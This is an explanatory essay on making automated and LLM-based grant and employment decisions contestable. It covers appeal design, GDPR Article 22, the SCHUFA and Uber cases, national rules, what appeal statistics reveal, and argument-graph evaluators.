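*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) reviews proposals for making automated decisions contestable. One of the most detailed, by Lyons and colleagues (2021), starts with four policy questions: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review applies. It then sets out a procedure in which the organisation notifies the person of the decision, tells her that she can contest it, and gives her an explanation. She needs a way to start a challenge, and starting one must lead to a review.

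Many people don't challenge a verdict because they don't know they can. In a survey published by the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could demand human intervention in an automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fund could address this cheaply by printing the deadline and address for appeals beside the reason for rejection.

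The person who hears the appeal must be free to disagree with the first verdict. The model's suggested grade can anchor her as easily as it can the first reader, so she should read the full application and the objection before she sees what the model wrote.

Running the model again is a poor way to correct a verdict. Suppose an application has a 10% chance of passing on each run. If the fund allows five reruns and accepts any pass, the application has a 41% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9⁵), whatever its merits. But if the software cuts off page nine every time, an applicant whose budget is on that page could fail all five.

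The second reader also needs the power to change the result. In its 2025 draft on human intervention, the AP argued that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. In a grants programme, she also needs money left to award. If the fund commits its entire budget before hearing appeals, she can only invite a successful appellant to apply again next year.

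Lyons and colleagues' procedure ends with the review of one decision. If a fund considers page nine only for the applicant who complained, it corrects her verdict but leaves the page limit in place for everyone else. A good procedure therefore also needs a way to find similar cases.

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish a contestation *rule*, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance, from a contestation *standard*, which gives people a right to contest but leaves the details to others. They also separate procedural rights from substantive ones. A right to have a person reread an application is procedural, while a right not to lose a grant because of one's religion is substantive and gives the applicant a ground to argue. Applicants need both kinds, because a rereading may end in the same verdict if they have no ground to argue, and a strong argument may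 go unheard if nobody has to review it.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the operator of a system should bear the burden of proof, not the person who contests its decision. The fund holds the prompt, the rubric and the text the model received, so an applicant could rarely prove a fault on her own. The fund can reasonably expect her to identify what she disputes, but it should then have to show that the verdict follows from the rubric and the evidence.

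### Disputing the facts or the rubric

An objection can concern the facts, the way the fund applied its rubric, or the rubric itself.

| What the applicant disputes | Example | Who can settle it | Who else may be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | "My budget is on page nine." | Anyone with the full application | Applicants whose documents the software also cut |
| How the fund applied the rubric | "'Families on the estate' does say who will benefit." | An assessor who knows the rubric | Applicants who used similar wording |
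| The rubric | "Neighbours here share the work, so we have no single organiser." | The trustees | Everyone the criterion counted against, including people who never applied |

Factual disputes are the easiest to settle, so an organisation may be tempted to hear only those. If the only question on the appeal form is "Which information did we get wrong?", applicants have nowhere to raise the objection about shared work. The fund got no information wrong, because the group has no single organiser and the rubric calls for one. The second reader couldn't uphold the objection without departing from the rubric. She can only pass it to the trustees, so there needs to be a way for such objections to reach them.

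If the trustees agree that the criterion is unfair, they also have to decide when the change takes effect. Applying it only to the appellant would be unfair to others who failed for the same reason. Applying it to the whole round means rereading all of that round's applications, and this still wouldn't help the groups without an organiser that read the criterion and didn't apply.

People can raise some of these objections before the system evaluates anyone. The legal scholar Marco Almada argues that people should be able to contest the assumptions and design choices at each stage of a system's development. The fund could publish its draft rubric and invite tenants' groups to comment while the criteria are still easy to change. Appeals would still be necessary, because professional bid-writers would probably respond in greater numbers than volunteers, and few people would guess from a draft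 that the software reads only eight pages.

A challenger can also argue that the decision-maker had no authority, as the humanities grantees successfully did. This objection may succeed no matter how good the evaluation was.

### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. National Law Review's examples of such effects include losing income, credit or insurance, or having a job application rejected. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that safeguards are still compulsory when an exception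 applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Article 22's right to contest a decision is much closer to a standard than to a rule. The article does not specify how quickly the organisation must review an objection or what the reviewer must read.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

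The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

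*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes the Court's approach as a prohibition in principle. Under this approach, an organisation must fit within an exception from the start, even if nobody objects.

Suppose a company runs an LLM evaluator that grades job applicants, and employers reject nearly everyone with a grade below 3. Under the ruling, the company may itself be making automated decisions, even though the employers reject the applicants. It is less clear how heavily an employer must rely on the grade for this to apply, since a high rate of agreement can also reflect justified trust.

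Article 22 may offer little to an applicant to the charitable fund. A decision on a small grant might not affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply, and an application from a neighbourhood group may contain little personal data about the person who wrote it. The fund may have to offer appeals because they are fair and useful rather than because a law requires them.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

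On 21 August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers temporarily if it detected possible fraud or low ratings, and the AP found that it removed some permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked. CNIL, the French data protection authority, cooperated in the investigation, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

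Uber has appealed and disputes part of the account. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

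The number of drivers is relevant to the size of the penalty but not to whether a person took part in the decisions. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. The fine may still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under legal challenge by May 2026.

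The software in this case acted when a driver's data crossed a threshold and did not involve a language model. Article 22 applies equally to simple rules and neural networks, because it depends on how a decision is made and how it affects the person. An LLM evaluator that blocked accounts by itself would face the same objection.

The AP's finding also doesn't settle the harder cases, because it concerned decisions that no person had looked at, and most organisations that use LLM evaluators can name a reviewer. National Law Review considers a nominal review, or routine approval of a system's recommendation, unlikely to be sufficient. The reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation, and the fund's officer lacks both the information and the time.

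### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that an organisation may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

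The dispute is over what "necessary" should mean. A person could in principle make almost any decision, so the contract exception would cover very little if that possibility ruled out automation. Barczentewicz calls the Commission's clarification its most useful one on this article. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that if necessity depends on how a company designed its service, the company can justify automation by building a business that relies on it. For example, a lender that promised an answer in ten seconds could argue that its contracts required automated refusals. Each side is right about a defect in the other's reading, and the EU's final wording will have to set a limit between the two.

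The member states have changed their position during the negotiations. *Datenschutz-Reform*, a German news report on their first draft, says that they wanted to keep fully automated decisions prohibited. By May 2026, according to Barczentewicz, their draft kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording. It also moved the clarification about necessity to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but does not bind as an article does.

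Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The May draft is an unreliable guide to that position. It had reduced a provision on using personal data for AI to a recital, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) describes an October text in which the provision is an article again. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

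### Colorado, the United Kingdom and Italy

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which can include a recommendation that a person then approves. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) sets out the duties, which start on 1 January 2027. An organisation has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the technology's role in plain language. The affected person can ask to see certain personal data and correct mistakes in it. They can also request meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

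That qualification could matter most where automated evaluation is most common. A company that rejects 100,000 job applicants a year might argue that it can't afford to have people review thousands of appeals, although the money it saves by using a model could help pay for those reviews.

Enforcement in Colorado is also on hold, though the law remains in place. An April 2026 court order bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur before a court rules on a planned request to suspend the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The request is due within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final regulations.

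California instead gives businesses an incentive to provide appeals. A business that offers a qualifying human appeal can avoid some duties to let people opt out of automated decisions.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances, unless they involve especially sensitive personal data. An organisation can now rely on its "legitimate interests", which EU law does not accept as a basis for such decisions. Mills & Reeve stress that the decisions are lawful only with safeguards, including information about the automation and a way to contest the result and get human review. Because the change moves protection from before the decision to after it, the quality of the appeal matters more, and people who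 do not appeal lose more than they would under a prohibition.

The UK regulator expects employers to tell jobseekers about their right to challenge a decision. It also expects employers to test regularly for bias, which can reveal problems that no individual has complained about.

Italy went in the opposite direction for employment. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) describes Legislative Decree No. 179, in force since 23 October 2026. The decree requires "effective and independent" human decision-making for an employer's final decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline and performance assessment, and employees cannot waive this requirement. Decisions that breach it are void, so a worker dismissed by software alone would not have to persuade her employer that the software was wrong.

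However, the decree excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when these steps eliminate a candidate. If a model rejects 7,500 of 10,000 candidates and a manager interviews the rest, the Italian requirement applies only to the final choice. The rejected candidates would have to rely on other law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Main limit |
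|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rule |
| United Kingdom | Similar decisions, which organisations may now automate more widely | Information, human review and a chance to contest | Much of the protection depends on the person objecting |
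| Colorado | Those that the technology materially influences | Notice, correction of data and human review | Review only where commercially reasonable; enforcement on hold |
| Italy | An employer's final decisions | A human decision, and an explanation on request | Excludes candidate selection |

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

An appeal procedure can correct only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose 20% of the fund's 300 wrongly rejected applicants appeal, along with 5% of the 7,200 rightly rejected ones. The fund receives 60 + 360 = 420 appeals. A perfect reviewer would uphold the 60 valid appeals and dismiss the rest, but 240 of the 300 mistakes would remain.

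The success rate is 60 ÷ 420, or 14%. The director can't conclude from this figure that about 14% of all rejections are wrong, or that the rejections nobody appealed are right. In each row of this table, the fund receives the same 420 appeals and upholds the same 60.

| Wrong rejections | Share of wrongly rejected applicants who appeal | Mistakes left after the appeals | Share of unappealed rejections that are wrong |
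|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80% | 15 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 20% | 240 | 3.4% |
| 600 | 10% | 540 | 7.6% |

To tell these situations apart, the fund has to read some of the 7,080 rejections that nobody appealed. A random sample of 200 would probably contain no mistakes in the first case, about seven in the middle case and about 15 in the last.

Appeals can also favour people who already have an advantage. Suppose half of the 300 wrongly rejected applications came from professional bid-writers and half from volunteers, and 30% of the professionals appealed but only 10% of the volunteers did. If a perfect reviewer handled the appeals, the professionals would receive 45 of the 60 corrections. The evaluator would have made equal numbers of mistakes against both groups, but 135 of the volunteers' applications would remain wrongly rejected, compared with 105 of the professionals'.

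Appeals also won't reveal the 800 applications that the evaluator wrongly passed. Those applicants have no reason to complain, and rejected applicants don't know who received money in their place. If the fund adjusts the prompt using only successful appeals, it will tend to make the evaluator more lenient, because every successful appeal is a case where the evaluator was too strict.

Real appeal figures need the same caution. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision about their content to a certified out-of-court body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reportedly reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this rate cannot be applied to moderation decisions in general. It also does not measure how many posts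 or accounts the platforms restored, because the rulings do not bind them.

Texas uses an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests. The Dallas school district reportedly asked for human rescoring of about 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44% came back with higher scores. A district has good reason to pick tests it expects to improve, so the engine's overall error rate could be far lower. But human markers still raised the scores of about 2,000 pupils, which is a serious problem if those scores affect their schooling. Rescoring costs $50 if the score does not rise, which a family has to weigh before asking, while a district can spread the risk over thousands of tests.

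Some procedures put human review before the decision instead. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system analyses the case and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. This review covers every case, including those of people who would never appeal. It also places a heavy burden on the arbitrator, because US courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds and usually leave ordinary mistakes uncorrected. The most informative statistic would be how often arbitrators change the draft when it contains an error that experts have already identified.

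### Disputing a single step

An applicant who receives only a general grade has to challenge the whole verdict. Some pipelines let her dispute a single step, and software then recalculates the result. With point-matching, for example, if she shows that the model missed the costs she listed, her score can rise from 4 out of 6 to 6 out of 6 without anyone reconsidering the rest.

Argument graphs extend this idea to reasons that conflict. A graph contains a claim, arguments for and against it, and further arguments about those arguments. In 2024 Gabriel Freedman and colleagues described a system in which a language model writes the arguments and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. An explicit formula then computes the verdict. One formula they used first combines the arguments on each side:

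combined strength = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

It then adjusts the claim's starting strength. If the attack is stronger than the support,

final strength = start − start × (attack − support)

and if the support is stronger,

final strength = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)

For the tool library, the claim might be "This plan is credible", with a starting strength of 0.5. The argument that residents have promised regular help supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and the argument that the plan has no budget attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. The fund rejects anything below 0.5.

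The applicant now counters the second argument, that there is no budget, with a new argument that the budget is on page nine. The officer confirms this and gives the new argument a strength of 1. The strength of the second argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, and the strength of the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The plan passes, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Unlike a written rationale, this assures the applicant that the argument about the budget determined the verdict, because the formula used it, and that removing the argument has a predictable effect. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under the formulas they used, strengthening an argument in favour of a claim cannot lower the claim's final strength. An ordinary language model offers no such guarantee, so adding a true and favourable sentence may lower an applicant's grade.

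They tested the system on three sets of true-or-false claims, one of them medical, and found it about as accurate as more usual ways of prompting a model. A verdict that people can dispute would therefore not have to be much less accurate. But the claims had known answers, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for judgments such as "credible" or "deserving". The tests also didn't measure whether rejected applicants could find a faulty argument and correct it.

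The graph also shifts some of the opacity to the model's choice of arguments and their strengths. Nobody may know why the model gave the missing budget a strength of 0.8 rather than 0.5. At 0.5, the plan would have passed initially, with a final strength of 0.55. An applicant can dispute such a number only if the fund has a standard for setting it.

A professional bid-writer could also learn to exploit the formula, because it treats arguments as separate even when they repeat one another. Five versions of the same weak point, each with a strength of 0.3, have a combined strength of 0.83. Someone would need to merge duplicates and check new arguments, which would bring back some of the work the fund wanted to save. The method is therefore better suited to a few disputed cases than to every application, and it works best where the parties disagree about specific facts or reasons.

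### Group challenges and similar cases

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. For example, among applications with thin budgets, the fund's evaluator may reject 30% of those written formally but 60% of those written informally. To find such a pattern, a federation of neighbourhood groups could collect its members' results. With ten applications of each kind, 3 formal and 6 informal rejections could easily be chance. With 30 of each, 9 and 18 rejections would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, which is enough reason to ask the fund for its complete figures.

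The federation would need both the successful and the rejected applications, and would have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar. The fund could do this more accurately with its own records. The 2022 framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which Hirsbrunner and colleagues discuss, includes tools for third-party scrutiny among the features of a contestable system. An appeal procedure that accepts only individuals' objections to their own verdicts would exclude third parties.

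The Uber case depended on collective action. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, helped French drivers obtain data about the decisions that affected them. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The complaint also led to earlier fines over transparency and data transfers.

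The decision on Uber's automated suspensions took six years, and Uber had stopped them by then. The fine does not repay drivers for lost income, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation. A regulator can establish that a practice was unlawful and deter others from copying it, but a driver whose account was blocked in error needed a person to review the case that week.

An organisation can correct similar cases much faster if it treats a successful challenge as evidence that the pipeline may have made the same error elsewhere. In 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that the scores on some of her pupils' state test essays did not match what the children had written. The state's testing contractor, which used AI to score the essays, reportedly found about 1,400 with incorrect scores. It rescored them, and the state corrected the results that August. Most of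 the affected pupils had their scores corrected without having to discover the mistake or appeal.

The fund could make such checks automatic. Its 500 rejected applications with long attachments include 150 mistakes. If applicants in this group appeal at the usual rates, about 48 will appeal, and 30 of them will be right. The fund should reopen the rest after the first successful appeal about page nine. Those 452 applications contain 120 more mistakes, and a second reader could review them in about 75 hours at ten minutes each. If she made no errors, she would correct twice as many verdicts as all 420 appeals, which take 70 hours at the same speed. This would leave 120 of the original 300 mistakes, compared with 240 after appeals alone.

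This works well because software can find every attachment longer than eight pages. Other causes are harder to search for. If the second reader upholds an appeal because the evaluator undervalued an unconventional plan, somebody has to decide which other plans are unconventional in the same way, and a model used for that search might miss the ones the evaluator misjudged. Some mistakes are isolated. When an application narrowly fails in one run and passes in most others, the fund should look at other close results instead of other applications on the same subject.

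The fund should also decide in advance whether reopening a verdict can make anyone worse off. Page nine might show that a project which passed had no permission to use its building. Reversing the verdict would make it accurate, but the group may already have hired staff, and applicants might hesitate to point out a fault if their neighbours could lose a grant as a result. The fund could reopen rejections in the current round and correct wrongful passes only before it pays out the grants.

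Mistakes in previous rounds are even harder to correct. If the page limit applied last year, the fund has already spent the money those applicants might have received. It could tell them about the mistake and give them priority in the next round if it still has a record of where the software cut their attachments.
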